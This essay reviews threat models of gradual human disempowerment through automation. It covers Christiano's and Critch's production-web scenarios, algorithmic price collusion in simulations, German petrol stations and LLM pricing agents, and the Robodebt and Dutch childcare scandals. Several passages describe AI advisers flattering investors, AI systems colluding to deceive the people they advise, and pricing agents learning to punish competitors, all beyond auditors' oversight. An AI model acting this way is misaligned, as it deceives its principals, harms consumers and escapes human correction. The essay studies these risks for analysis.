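Christiano expects dishonest methods to dominate eventually. Companies would earn their profits mostly by manipulating consumers and capturing regulators, and the police would reduce complaints by suppressing them. He doesn't show that this must happen, but it is plausible, because once a company has made its letters as clear as they can be, V hardly varies and most of the remaining ways to improve the score are tricks.

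The insurer can ban the tricks it knows about or choose a better measure, and Christiano agrees that such repairs work for a while. But he worries that the system will become too complex for people to find the tricks themselves. People would then need software to find the tricks, and would have to judge that software by some measurable result too. He does not estimate when repairs would stop working.

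He also applies it to investors, whose loss of influence is the hardest to explain. Investors might own shares in increasingly profitable companies and try to use the money to change the world, but their advisers would only convince them that they had succeeded. They would be rich on paper but have little influence, much as in Davidson's story about flattering AI.

### Competition keeps whatever spreads

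Somebody has to choose the insurer's measure, and could choose a different one. By contrast, Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes robust agent-agnostic processes, which tend to reach the same end no matter who carries out which steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. The group still arrives if people at the front and back change places, and anyone who wanders off will hurry to catch up.

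Critch tells several versions of the same story about automated companies. They differ in whether software replaces managers or engineers first, and in whether companies bypass slow human banks or the banks automate themselves to keep up. These differences hardly matter, because in every version customers and investors favour the companies that produce faster. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped Critch with the concept, says that the structure of a market, such as whether it has monopolies or unions, explains more about such processes than the choices of particular firms.

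If Critch is right, making one company's AI safer or shutting it down would not change the outcome, because a competitor would do the same thing. He would instead reduce the competitive pressure, though he concedes that nobody has worked out what level would be tolerable. He also thinks some of these processes are good, and supports a proposed market in which private regulators compete to find better ways of controlling AI.

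The speed of selection depends on whether automated firms outgrow their competitors or their competitors copy them. Suppose fully automated firms start with 1% of a market and grow by 20% a year, while the others grow by 5%. The automated firms take about 34 years to reach half the market, which leaves time for people to pass a law or change their minds. But the other firms can buy the same software, so automation can spread much faster than the firms that started it can grow. The variation that Armstrong and Shah found between companies suggests that selection pressure was still fairly weak in 2025.

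Drexler expects selection among services too. Bostrom argued that agents with very different goals would all try to preserve themselves and acquire resources, since both help with almost any goal. Drexler thinks an economy of services would show the same tendencies without any such agent, because people keep software that is useful and doesn't break itself, and give more resources to services that sell. He calls these tendencies "tropisms", after the way a plant grows towards light, and says treating them as the will of a superintelligence would be like attributing a will to an ecosystem.

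Drexler is right that a tropism is less dangerous than a will in one respect. An economy doesn't anticipate a regulator's next move or hide from it. But the absence of a will is only partly reassuring, because ecosystems, which he uses as a comparison, can change in ways that harm people and are very hard to undo. He recommends using the models researchers developed for agents to look for unintended agent-like behaviour in combined services.

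### Automated firms that trade with each other

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI, divides Critch's story into four steps. First, AI spreads while it helps its users. Companies then gradually hand control to AI, to work faster and because automated companies can close deals faster with each other than with people. People fail to agree on when to slow down. Finally, automated companies in mining, construction, electricity, freight and manufacturing can supply one another with everything they need and no longer have a commercial reason to look after people.

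Critch and Russell call this group of companies a "production web". For a long time it makes people better off, with cheap goods and generous payments to those who lose their jobs. The companies pursue a mixture of profit, size, market share and status, which their software has inferred from the past decisions of business leaders. Auditors can't follow what the companies are doing, and even the directors can't tell whether the companies still serve people. By the time the harm becomes obvious, people depend on the web for food and water, so shutting it down could cause decades of hardship.

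Firms can sell most of their output to each other and still depend on final customers. Roughly two-fifths of the output of American businesses goes to other businesses as materials and services. A steel mill that sells to a carmaker may never deal with a driver, but it loses orders when drivers stop buying cars. If firms sell a share *a* of their output to each other, each dollar of sales to final customers supports 1/(1−*a*) dollars of output. That is about $1.70 when the share is 40% and $10 when it is 90%. Even at 90%, output halves if final customers halve their spending.

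The loop closes only if companies keep investing in production that no person will ever benefit from. Their shareholders could stop this by asking to be paid the money instead. Directors might well let software negotiate without consulting them because consultation loses deals, even if each board wishes the others would slow down. They would then lose control over how the company operates, but not over its profits. They would lose control over the profits too only if companies pursued growth for its own sake, which would make those companies closer to Drexler's "money-maximizers" than to a set of bounded services.

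Critch and Russell compare the web to the oil and tobacco industries, which people built and then found very hard to regulate. The comparison is fair, but because both industries made their owners rich and politically powerful, it fits a concentration of power better than a loss for everyone.

### Pricing programs that learn not to compete

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple programs would learn to keep prices high without instructions to do so. They simulated a market with two firms, each of which used a program to choose among 15 prices in every round. A program knew only the two prices from the previous round. It kept a table with a score for each price in each of the 225 possible situations, 3,375 scores in all, and updated one of them after every round:

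new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit + δ × best score in the next situation)

Here α is the weight given to new experience, and δ is the value of a dollar of profit next round relative to a dollar now. The programs chose prices at random at first, then increasingly chose the price with the highest score. This method, Q-learning, is one of the simplest kinds of reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards.

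If the product cost $1 to make, two competing firms would charge about $1.47, while two firms acting as a monopoly would charge a little over $1.90. The programs usually settled on a price in between, often $1.78. Calvano and colleagues measured how much of the extra profit from a perfect monopoly the firms obtained, with 0% meaning full competition. The figure was about 85% with two firms, 64% with three and 56% with four.

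High prices alone don't prove collusion, because the programs might have failed to learn that a lower price would earn more. The researchers therefore forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other responded by lowering its own price from $1.78 to about $1.54, and in most cases both returned to the old price within five to seven rounds. This response made the original cut unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. Each program had learned to punish the other for competing, though the two could not communicate.

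With typical settings, the programs needed about 850,000 rounds to settle down, which would take eight years at one round every five minutes. They began to raise prices well before that, but a real market would change many times in eight years. Training them in a simulator first only partly solved this problem. When the researchers paired trained programs with new partners, the extra profit fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

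These programs were less bounded than a translation service, because their choices depended on what would happen after the current sale. They weighted a dollar in the next round at 95% of a dollar now. When Calvano and colleagues lowered that weight to 35%, the extra profit fell to 16%, and most of what remained could have come from rounding prices to the nearest of the 15 options. Programs that count only today's sales should therefore mostly compete, but they can still raise prices by mistake. Earlier research found that pricing software that ignores competitors may underestimate how many customers a lower price would attract, and so charge too much.

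### Petrol stations in Germany

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) looked for the same effect in a real market. German petrol stations must report their price changes to a public database meant to help drivers find cheap fuel. Pricing software became widely available in 2017, but there was no record of which stations used it.

Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, explain how they identified adopters in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. They looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, how fast it responded to rivals, and how it reacted to oil prices and local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changed within four weeks, and about 20% of stations qualified. Most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, as expected.

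Stations that adopt pricing software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits. Assad and colleagues therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, reasoning that headquarters often help pay for new technology. By this estimate, adoption raised margins, the difference between a station's price and its costs, by about 15%. They found no increase at stations without local competitors, so the software didn't seem to be just better at judging what drivers would pay.

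In places with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted algorithmic pricing. When they all did, margins rose by almost 40%, according to Clark and Ershov. After adoption, stations became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow an increase. This resembles the punishment in the simulations.

The method has a weakness, since a brand modernising its stations may also have changed its pricing for other reasons. The estimates have also changed since an early working paper by Assad and the same co-authors, which put the increases at 9% for stations with competitors and 28% for pairs of stations that had both adopted. Nobody knows whether neighbouring stations used the same software or different products. Still, the finding that margins rose only when every local station adopted is hard to explain unless the software weakened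 competition.

Drivers' main explicit control over a station's prices is their ability to buy elsewhere. This works less well if every nearby station responds to a price cut within minutes, because then no station can win customers by cutting prices. But the loss is small. A station that used to earn 8 cents a litre would earn about 11, and its manager could still switch the software off.

Fast responses matter for a reason that a simple model makes clear. Suppose a station earns 10 per round when everyone competes, 15 when everyone keeps prices high, and 22 while it undercuts the others. If they notice after k rounds and compete from then on, undercutting doesn't pay when:

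δ^k ≥ (22 − 15) / (22 − 10) ≈ 0.58

If rivals respond to a price cut after one round, high prices can last as long as firms consider a dollar in the next round worth at least 58 cents now. If rivals take five rounds to respond, that dollar must be worth at least about 90 cents. Software that watches every competitor all day can therefore keep prices high among firms that would otherwise have been too impatient to keep them high.

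Drexler had listed similar conditions when he asked whether AI systems might collude to deceive the people they advise. He wrote that collusion is easier among a few similar participants who make repeated decisions that everyone can observe. He thought developers could easily avoid it by using many different systems that don't see one another's actions. That is good advice for a laboratory, which controls its own systems, but petrol station owners can't choose how many rivals they have, and they display their prices where those rivals can see them.

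### Language models that set prices

Large language models avoid the problem of slow learning because training has already given them a great deal of information about business. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had them set prices in much the same game as Calvano and colleagues. The models quickly reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. Fish and colleagues report similar results for auctions in a version updated in August 2026.

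Small, seemingly harmless differences in the wording of the instructions had a large effect on prices. A manager could therefore unknowingly raise prices by rephrasing a sentence. Some evidence also suggested that the models avoided price cuts partly because cuts could start a price war.

It is less certain here than in the earlier simulations that the models are colluding. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) points out that researchers had inferred punishment from how prices moved together, what the models wrote, or how they behaved after someone changed their plans. Forcing a price cut would show more directly whether undercutting would be profitable. If models punish each other for competing, a regulator has to break up that pattern, but if they only misjudge the market, better data might be enough.

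The experiments also tended to use identical models, whereas real competitors will probably use different ones. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) considers models that differ in patience or in access to market data. In its theoretical model, a firm with poor data can't reliably tell when its rival has cut prices, so it can't credibly threaten to punish the cut, and both firms need more patience to keep prices high. Companies started using language models to set prices too recently for researchers to check these findings against public data, so there is no study of language models comparable to the German one yet.

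### RealPage

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to the owners of large apartment buildings. Many of its customers compete for the same tenants, and they gave RealPage private data on their leases, which the software used to recommend rents to others. A landlord could review each recommendation or set the software to accept it automatically. By June 2023, Clark and Ershov report, tenants had filed more than 20 lawsuits claiming that the arrangement let landlords coordinate on higher rents. The US Department of Justice and eight states sued RealPage in August 2024, and the White House later that year estimated the average cost to tenants in affected buildings at about $70 a month.

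RealPage settled with the Justice Department in November 2025. It admitted no wrongdoing and paid no fine, but it agreed to stop using competitors' private data when the software calculates a rent. It may still train its models on such data if the data are at least a year old. It also agreed to accept an independent monitor and to redesign features that discouraged landlords from lowering rents. Separately, more than two dozen landlords agreed to pay tenants over $140 million in total.

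RealPage's software is clearly a bounded service, but it is a poor example of an outcome that nobody chose. According to the government's complaint, RealPage pitched it to landlords partly by saying that they would do better if they all succeeded than if they competed. People designed the arrangement, and they could change it once a court case gave them a reason to. The German case is more worrying in this respect, because nobody has found evidence that the stations or their software suppliers intended to weaken competition.

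### The Flash Crash

Bounded programs can also interact in ways that people notice immediately. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, an investment company used a program to sell 75,000 American stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The company had set the program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

High-frequency trading programs bought many of the contracts and then quickly sold them to each other. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. This raised the trading volume, so the selling program sold even faster. The Dow Jones index fell by about 9% from the previous day's close, and shares in some large companies briefly sold for a cent. Investigators and economists still disagree about how much of the crash the selling program caused. Prosecutors later charged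 a London trader with manipulating the market that day.

Critch and Russell put the loss at more than a trillion dollars within minutes. Another automatic system made the first useful intervention, although they credit people with reversing the loss. The futures exchange's software paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover when trading resumed. People then cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. The Dow closed about 3% down, and regulators soon introduced automatic pauses for individual shares.

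The market recovered quickly because many investors had a good idea of what the shares were worth and could profit by buying them cheaply. Nobody makes money by removing an extra three cents from the price of a litre of petrol if all the local stations benefit from it. The extra margin can last for years, and drivers may never notice it. A system of services could therefore be very well protected against crashes but have no protection against gradual changes like this one.

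### What competition law can handle

These problems may not require a new theory. People have used misleading measures, formed cartels and polluted rivers for centuries, and governments have dealt with many of these problems through competition law and regulation. Even collusion by computer dates back to at least the early 1990s, when the US government sued eight airlines for using a shared fare database to signal price increases to each other. Settlements ended the practice. In a separate article on competition policy, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues accept that algorithms can help firms collude in several ways that raise no new legal issue, but they still consider algorithmic collusion a real risk.

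The RealPage settlement supports this view, because the exchange of private data gave the law an obvious target. The law is harder to apply when no such exchange takes place. Hotel guests in Las Vegas sued several operators over shared pricing software, but a court dismissed the case, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in August 2025. Most competition laws prohibit agreements between firms, and a firm that independently buys pricing software has not agreed to anything with its rivals. These laws therefore don't cover programs that learn on their own to punish price cuts.

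Lawmakers could close this gap. Clark and Ershov suggest that regulators test pricing software in simulated markets and flag programs that respond to price cuts in ways that keep prices high. A German advisory commission has proposed that, if evidence of harm emerges, companies that break competition law might have to prove that their algorithms didn't contribute. Calvano and colleagues think enforcement could become easier in one way, because regulators can rerun pricing software to see what it would have done if a competitor had lowered its price, which they can't do with a human manager.

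Firms have incentives to collude and to mislead customers with or without AI. AI lets them react faster and try more options, and it can produce the effects of an agreement without anyone having agreed. It also gives regulators a program they can test, which partly makes up for this as long as they can obtain the software and it hasn't changed since the period they are investigating.

The larger difficulty is that American courts judge most competition cases by the effect on consumers, mainly through prices and quality. High rents and fuel margins count as harm by this standard, but the production web lowers prices and improves products for years. Critch points out that it would be very hard to bring a case against the companies in it. The same is true of any arrangement that serves people well while their influence shrinks.

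Critch and Russell would prefer to regulate algorithms as governments regulate food. The small amount of lead in one meal does no noticeable harm, but lead builds up in the body, so regulators limit it in every product. This works because laboratories can measure the lead in a single product. Regulators would need a comparable test, which nobody has, to limit how much each service reduces human influence.

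## What happens when officials' discretion is automated

Government officials have been handing decisions to software since the 1960s, and public inquiries have examined some of the worst results in detail, so there is a long record of how this delegation affects human influence. The software replaces discretion, an official's freedom to judge how a rule applies to a particular case. For example, a benefits officer uses discretion when she accepts a late form from a man who has been in hospital.

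Discretion is a form of human influence because an official can make an exception when a rule leads to a result nobody intended. She also sees which cases go wrong, so she can warn her managers, and she can refuse an instruction she thinks is cruel or illegal. Kulveit and colleagues count discretion among the things that tie states to human values. They also explain that a government might want to get rid of it because software that works as intended doesn't take bribes, build up its own power base or object on grounds of conscience.

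However, this influence belongs to unelected officials. An officer who ignores a law that most voters wanted reduces the voters' influence, and software that applies the law exactly can restore some of it. Whether automating discretion disempowers people depends on who gains control of the rules and whether anyone can still change them when they go wrong.

### From the counter to the system designer

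The political scientist Michael Lipsky argued in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) that police officers, welfare workers and other officials who deal directly with the public effectively make policy. They have too many cases and too little time, and the routines they adopt to cope determine who gets a benefit or a fine. A legislature may never have considered these routines.

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces how discretion moved away from officials in two Dutch agencies. Officials at the student grants department once knew many applicants, sometimes phoned them to ask how they were getting on, and had great freedom to decide how much each student needed. In the mid-1960s the department began to use computers, at first mainly to store files and print letters. But automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, and by the early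 1980s officials did little more than accept or reject the computer's proposals. A law passed in 1986 set out the assessment in such detail that clerks only had to type in the forms, and a person considered a case only if the student objected. By about 2000, the clerks were disappearing too, because students entered the data themselves.

Traffic fines changed more suddenly. Until 1990, a Dutch police officer who stopped a speeding driver could let him off with a warning, and a prosecutor or judge could later consider why he had been speeding. A new law then moved these offences out of criminal law, and cameras and a central computer took over most of the enforcement. A driver who went 15 kilometres an hour too fast now owed a fixed sum whatever the circumstances. Prosecutors could previously reduce a fine if the driver showed that a road sign was missing, but the new law didn't allow this.

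Somebody still had to decide such things as how to define a vague term in the law or which agencies' records to link. Bovens and Zouridis argue that discretion passed to the system designers, lawyers and programmers who made these choices, and call the result a "system-level bureaucracy". In the student grants system, the designers had to turn the rules on travel expenses into code, and a court later rejected their interpretation. A designer who misreads a rule affects every applicant without meeting any of them, whereas an officer's misreading affects only her own cases, and a colleague may read the rule differently.

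Ministers and members of parliament approved each new computer system and each amendment to the rules, but Bovens and Zouridis found no explicit debate about whether the country wanted the transformation as a whole. This fits the definition of gradual disempowerment quite well, although the software was far simpler than modern AI.

Their account covers only large agencies that process thousands of similar cases under "if this, then that" rules. They left open whether teaching, nursing and policing would change in the same way. This limit is less reassuring now than it was in 2002, because language models can read a free-text letter and apply a vague standard to it.

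Automation also doesn't always make officials more rigid. De Boer and Raaphorst (2023), in *Automation and discretion*, used survey and factual data on 549 Dutch inspectors. Automation reduced the discretion inspectors felt they had. It also made them both more legalistic and more accommodating, but the loss of discretion explained neither effect. These inspectors still did the inspections, though. The two examples below show what can happen when officials no longer examine a case, or when they believe the rules leave them no choice.

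### Robodebt

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used an automated system known as Robodebt to recover welfare payments that it believed it had overpaid. Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, but the tax office held employers' reports of a person's total pay over a longer period, often a year. Robodebt divided that total evenly between the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had declared at the time.

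Suppose a woman earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half (all amounts here are in Australian dollars). To simplify the real rules, say the benefit was $550 a fortnight and fell by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. She earned nothing while claiming, so she was entitled to the full $550. But her employer reported $26,000 for the year, an average of $1,000 over 26 fortnights, and someone with that fortnightly income would be entitled to only $100. The system would therefore calculate an overpayment of $450 in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed, or $5,850 in total. With a 10% penalty, the demand would be $6,435, even though she owed nothing.

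People were first asked to explain the discrepancy online. If they didn't reply, or couldn't produce payslips from as long as five years earlier, the system used the average. Murphy (2021), the Federal Court judge in a class action's first settlement, called the scheme a "massive failure of public administration" in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*. He wrote that the flaw should have been obvious to ministers and senior officials, since many people on benefits have casual or intermittent work.

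Robodebt used simple arithmetic rather than machine learning. The government had averaged claimants' income before, but only in limited circumstances and often with the claimant's agreement that the average matched what they had earned. According to the official inquiry passages in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, compliance officers used to examine the file, talk to the claimant and ask employers for information before deciding whether there was a debt. They had reviewed about 20,000 files for each year. Robodebt removed most of this work and started with nearly 867,000 possible overpayments from three years, about 14 times as many cases as the officers had reviewed for the same years.

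This shows that removing people's influence takes little intelligence. The system only had to be cheap and able to create a debt without anyone checking, even if it was inaccurate or worse than the officers. Better AI could avoid this mistake, but it would also make it easier to remove people from decisions that can't be reduced to simple arithmetic like dividing by 26.

#### Who noticed

The people who handled the cases noticed problems early. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) describes how an assistant director in the Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, objected in 2014 that officials were putting the proposal forward without testing. Other public servants felt silenced when they raised concerns, and some left the service. Pilot results implied that 60% of the planned interventions would produce debts that were probably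 wrong.

In January 2017 a long-serving welfare worker told a journalist that staff had warned of incorrect debts and were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence people had already supplied. The minister responsible, Alan Tudge, dictated a response less than 15 minutes after hearing of the allegations, but it didn't address the incorrect debts. Soon afterwards the department introduced a manual check, which the inquiry took as tacit confirmation that some of the staff's concerns were valid.

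Outside checks also failed. The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, looked into the scheme in early 2017. The inquiry found that two departments deceived his office, and that one of them tried to avoid handing over unfavourable legal advice from 2014. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the judgment on the second settlement, adds that the government continued the scheme despite numerous tribunal decisions rejecting income averaging.

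The case therefore comes close to the test of influence suggested earlier, which was to find a time when public opinion moved and check whether the institution followed. According to the summary of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. The government kept it going for almost three more years and stopped raising debts from averages alone only in November 2019, when it faced challenges in court.

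People were in charge of this scheme. Ministers wanted savings, and managers measured success by the number of reviews and the money saved. In 2021 Murphy found little evidence that those responsible had known the scheme was unlawful, and remarked that one should usually choose a "stuff up" over a conspiracy. The Royal Commission, a public inquiry that began the following year, uncovered new evidence, and the settlement that Beach approved also covers a claim that officials knowingly or recklessly abused their powers. So automation gave a small number of people more control over the welfare system, and they used some of it to avoid being corrected. As with the insurer's claims software, automation concentrated human influence more than it transferred it to machines.

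#### What the government repaid

The government had unlawfully demanded at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly $4,100 each, and recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them. It later refunded nearly all of that money and cancelled the remaining debts. The first settlement added about $112 million in compensation, paid in 2022.

The second settlement, approved in June 2026, provides another $475 million for about 125,000 registered claimants. The court awarded $35 million of that to the company that financed the lawsuit, so claimants will receive about $3,500 each on average. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the scheme's total cost to the government so far at more than $2.4 billion. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, fixed payments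 are expected between October 2026 and March 2027, but people who chose an individual assessment, some of whom received their first demand in 2015, must wait until at least mid-2028.

People who didn't register by May 2026 will get nothing from the second settlement. Money also can't undo the worst harm, since some people killed themselves after receiving these demands. Some relatives can claim under the settlement if a death connected with a debt left them with a recognised psychiatric illness.

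### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Robodebt's errors came from its calculation. In the Netherlands, the tax authority's software helped select people for investigation, but the worst harm came from what officials did after the selection. Since 2005 the authority had paid childcare benefit in advance, based on parents' own estimates of their income and childcare costs, and checked the figures later. Parents had to pay part of the childcare costs themselves.

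Suppose a mother's childcare cost €12,000 a year, with the state paying €10,800 and the mother owing the other €1,200. If she could prove she had paid only €1,000 of her share, officials could demand the entire €10,800 back, not just the part related to the missing €200. The authority believed the law required this, and the country's highest administrative court agreed for years. The authority demanded tens of thousands of euros from many parents, and refused some of them a payment plan because it accused them of intent or gross negligence.

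From 2013 the authority also used a risk classification model, trained on past cases, to score how likely each application was to be wrong. Officials then examined the highest-scoring applications. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and concluded that this was unlawful and discriminatory. It fined the tax authority €2.75 million the following year. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reported that officials reviewing a high-risk application received no information about why the model had selected it.

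The model was only partly responsible for the affair. In some of the best-documented cases, human investigators suspected a childminding agency of fraud and stopped the benefits of all the parents who used it. Officials also remained involved in the decisions, unlike in the fully automated Robodebt system, but they thought they had no discretion over how much to reclaim. Bovens and Zouridis had warned in 2002 that applying rules without regard to circumstances could be a new form of arbitrariness. They had recommended clauses that allow exceptions in cases of hardship, but the law on these benefits had none.

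People noticed this problem early too. In 2014 the lawyer Eva González Pérez began challenging decisions against families in Eindhoven. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, wrote in a memo that the authority had acted wrongly and should compensate parents in that case, but her superiors did not follow her advice. The National Ombudsman recommended compensation for the same group that August, and from 2018 two members of parliament and journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws uncovered more of the affair.

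In October 2019 the administrative court changed its position and held that the authority could reclaim a proportionate amount. Under this new reading of the law, officials and judges had had discretion for years but had not used it. A parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice") in December 2020, blaming parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority, and the government resigned a month later.

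The state has since cancelled debts and promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognises as a victim. Nearly 70,000 parents applied, and the authorities have recognised more than 40,000. Many have waited years for a decision on their full losses, which can include homes, jobs and marriages. Statistics Netherlands found that about 2,000 children of affected parents were taken into care, but its comparison with similar families did not show that the affair had made this more likely.

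### Health insurance and rule-writing in 2026

Governments now usually promise that a person will make the final decision, but that person may still work under bad incentives. In January 2026, the US Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) began a six-year trial called WISeR in six states. Traditional Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, pays for most treatments without prior approval. Under WISeR, technology companies use AI to help check whether certain procedures, such as keyhole surgery for arthritic knees, meet Medicare's rules.

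CMS requires a licensed clinician to make any decision to refuse a request, and patients keep their usual right to appeal. However, it pays the companies a share of the spending they prevent, adjusted for the quality of their work. The purpose is to cut wasteful and sometimes harmful treatment, and a careful reviewer could do a lot of good. But an unjustified refusal can save as much money as a justified one, so much depends on whether the quality adjustment penalizes unjustified refusals. Robodebt's managers also measured success by savings. A clinician's involvement is little evidence by itself that a refusal is justified, because people in the earlier experiments readily deferred to a machine's recommendation.

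AI is also starting to help write the rules. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. A presentation to staff estimated that the software could do 80% to 90% of the writing, and the department's top lawyer reportedly told colleagues that he wanted rules that were "good enough". Bovens and Zouridis described designers who turned laws into software, but here the software would also draft the regulations, including many of the definitions and exceptions that determine how much discretion anyone has later. Officials would still have to approve each rule, and in most cases the public could comment on it and challenge it in court, which is more protection than Robodebt's victims had at the start.

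### Officials can be arbitrary too

Officials with discretion have also made unfair decisions. Dutch officials once decided that a female student needed a smaller grant than a male one because she could sew her own clothes. The head of the department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education. A student who got a sympathetic official benefited, but another in the same position might get nothing.

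Officials with discretion can decide similar cases very differently. "Refugee Roulette" (2007), by Jaya Ramji-Nogales and colleagues, compared the decisions of American immigration judges and found that one judge in Miami granted asylum to 88% of Colombian applicants and another to 5%. Nicole Maestas and colleagues estimated in 2013 that for 23% of applicants for US disability insurance, the outcome depended on which examiner they happened to get, which left them with almost no influence over it themselves.

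Software can make such decisions more consistent. Bovens and Zouridis cite research by Marga Groothuis and Jörgen Svensson, which found that decisions in comparable agencies complied with the law much more often when expert systems fully supported them. Most mistakes occurred when the system covered only part of the decision, because officials relied on it too heavily. Bovens and Zouridis suggest that such half-automated offices may therefore be worse than either people or software alone, which is a problem for governments that keep a person in the process as a safeguard. A review of the research, *Digital discretion*, suggests that automation can strengthen ethical and democratic values but weaken professional and relational ones.

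Software can also be easier to audit than thousands of officials. In 2023 Hadi Elzayn and colleagues estimated that the US tax authority audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others, although it doesn't record race. They traced much of the gap to the authority's focus on returns likely to contain errors in claims for certain tax credits. They calculated that looking for the largest amounts of unpaid tax instead would not produce the same gap. The authority acknowledged the problem within months and promised changes.

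Amsterdam went further and tested its software before relying on it. The city built a model to choose welfare applications for investigation, and adjusted it to reduce bias against some groups. In a 2023 pilot, the model was biased against other groups and little better than caseworkers at finding problems, so the city dropped it. Amsterdam's experience suggests that automating discretion need not be hard to reverse if a government runs a small trial, keeps its caseworkers and is willing to publish bad results.

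The British government has been less open. An internal assessment of software used to detect fraud in requests for benefit advances found significant disparities by age, disability and nationality. The assessment became public in December 2024 only after the Public Law Project, a campaign group, obtained it under freedom of information law. Being able to audit software does little to protect people if nobody outside the department can see the results.

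Officials can also apply an unlawful rule for many years without a system like Robodebt. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that Australia's welfare agency had used a different unlawful method of dividing income since around 2003, twelve years before Robodebt began. In February 2023 the Ombudsman learned that this method might have affected about 100,000 cases, though the agencies had been working on the problem since 2021. That makes it harder to blame Robodebt's errors on automation alone. The clearest difference is speed, since Robodebt reached more than four times as many people in just over four years.

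### Explanations and appeals

The usual remedy for bad automated decisions is a right to an explanation and an appeal to a human. Where the European Union's data protection law permits fully automated decisions with significant effects, it generally gives people the right to human intervention and to contest the result. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it, so a company cannot always avoid these rules by having a person formally make the final decision.

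In February 2025, the same court ruled on what explanation was owed to an Austrian woman who had been refused a €10-a-month phone contract because of her credit score. It held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how the system had used her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. It suggested that a company could explain how far different data would have changed the result. Such an explanation comes close to giving people influence as defined here, because it tells them what they could do to get a different outcome. But it gives them no say over whether the rule itself is reasonable.

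An explanation would have helped many of Robodebt's victims. If the agency had written "we divided your yearly income by 26" in its first letter, a seasonal worker could have seen the mistake immediately. An explanation would have helped Dutch parents less, because they knew what the authority wanted but couldn't satisfy it. A risk score is also harder to explain than a division, particularly if the officials who use the score don't know the reasons for it.

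A more basic limitation of appeals is that they correct only the decisions people contest. Suppose a faulty rule produces 100,000 wrong decisions, 5% of the people affected appeal and 80% of them win. That corrects 4,000 decisions and leaves 96,000 in place. Even if every appeal succeeded, 95,000 would remain. People who need benefits are often ill, short of money or afraid of the authorities, so there is no reason to expect those who appeal to be the ones who most need to.

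Robodebt was worse than this, because winning an appeal did not change the rule. Tribunal members repeatedly rejected income averaging, but the government kept using it for everyone else. It did not have to follow these decisions in other cases, and the tribunal didn't routinely publish its first-level social security decisions, so a claimant in Perth could not easily learn that one in Melbourne had already won on the same point. An official with discretion who lost an appeal might have handled her next case differently, but Robodebt kept making the same calculation until a senior person decided to stop it.

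The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the agency identify tribunal decisions that raise significant legal issues and bring them to the attention of senior officials, and that the tribunal's successor publish the important ones. It also recommended a clear route to review, a plain-language explanation of each automated process, publication of the rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them, and a body with the power to audit automated decisions. It further recommended giving frontline staff a better way to report problems. According to Services Australia, the government accepted 56 of the commission's recommendations, at least in principle, in November 2023.

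Bovens and Zouridis had suggested much the same two decades earlier, including public access to the decision rules and parliamentary review before an agency turns a law into software. Unlike individual appeals, such measures give the public some influence over the designers. They work best for rules as simple as Robodebt's. If an agency uses a language model to judge whether a claimant's explanation is convincing, it could publish the model's instructions and still be unable to tell her why it rejected her claim. An appeal to a human would then matter more, but only if that person can re-examine the evidence, overrule the software, and make the agency review everyone else it treated the same way.

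## Recommending, writing and advising: the delegation of cultural functions

Software now chooses much of what people read, helps them write and advises them on their private lives. It is harder to tell whether people lose influence in these cases than in decisions about benefits, because the software may also change what they want. The effects can also go unnoticed. A reader may never learn that her news feed omits one side of an argument, whereas a claimant who loses her benefits receives a decision that she can contest.

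### How services could loosen the limits on harmful ideas

Kulveit and colleagues describe culture (beliefs, customs, values, art and media) as a population of ideas that compete to spread. Some spread because they help the people who hold them, as recipes and money do, while others spread by exploiting people's weaknesses. Both kinds have so far needed human hosts, so the most destructive ideas have tended to die out with their followers.

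AI could loosen this limit by taking over some of the steps by which ideas pass from one person to the next. How far an idea spread would then depend partly on how easily software can process and copy it, and less on how useful it is to people. Ideas would also change faster. Societies have slowly learned to be wary of spam and online radicalisation, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that they will also need time to develop "antibodies" against convincing fakes and artificial companions.

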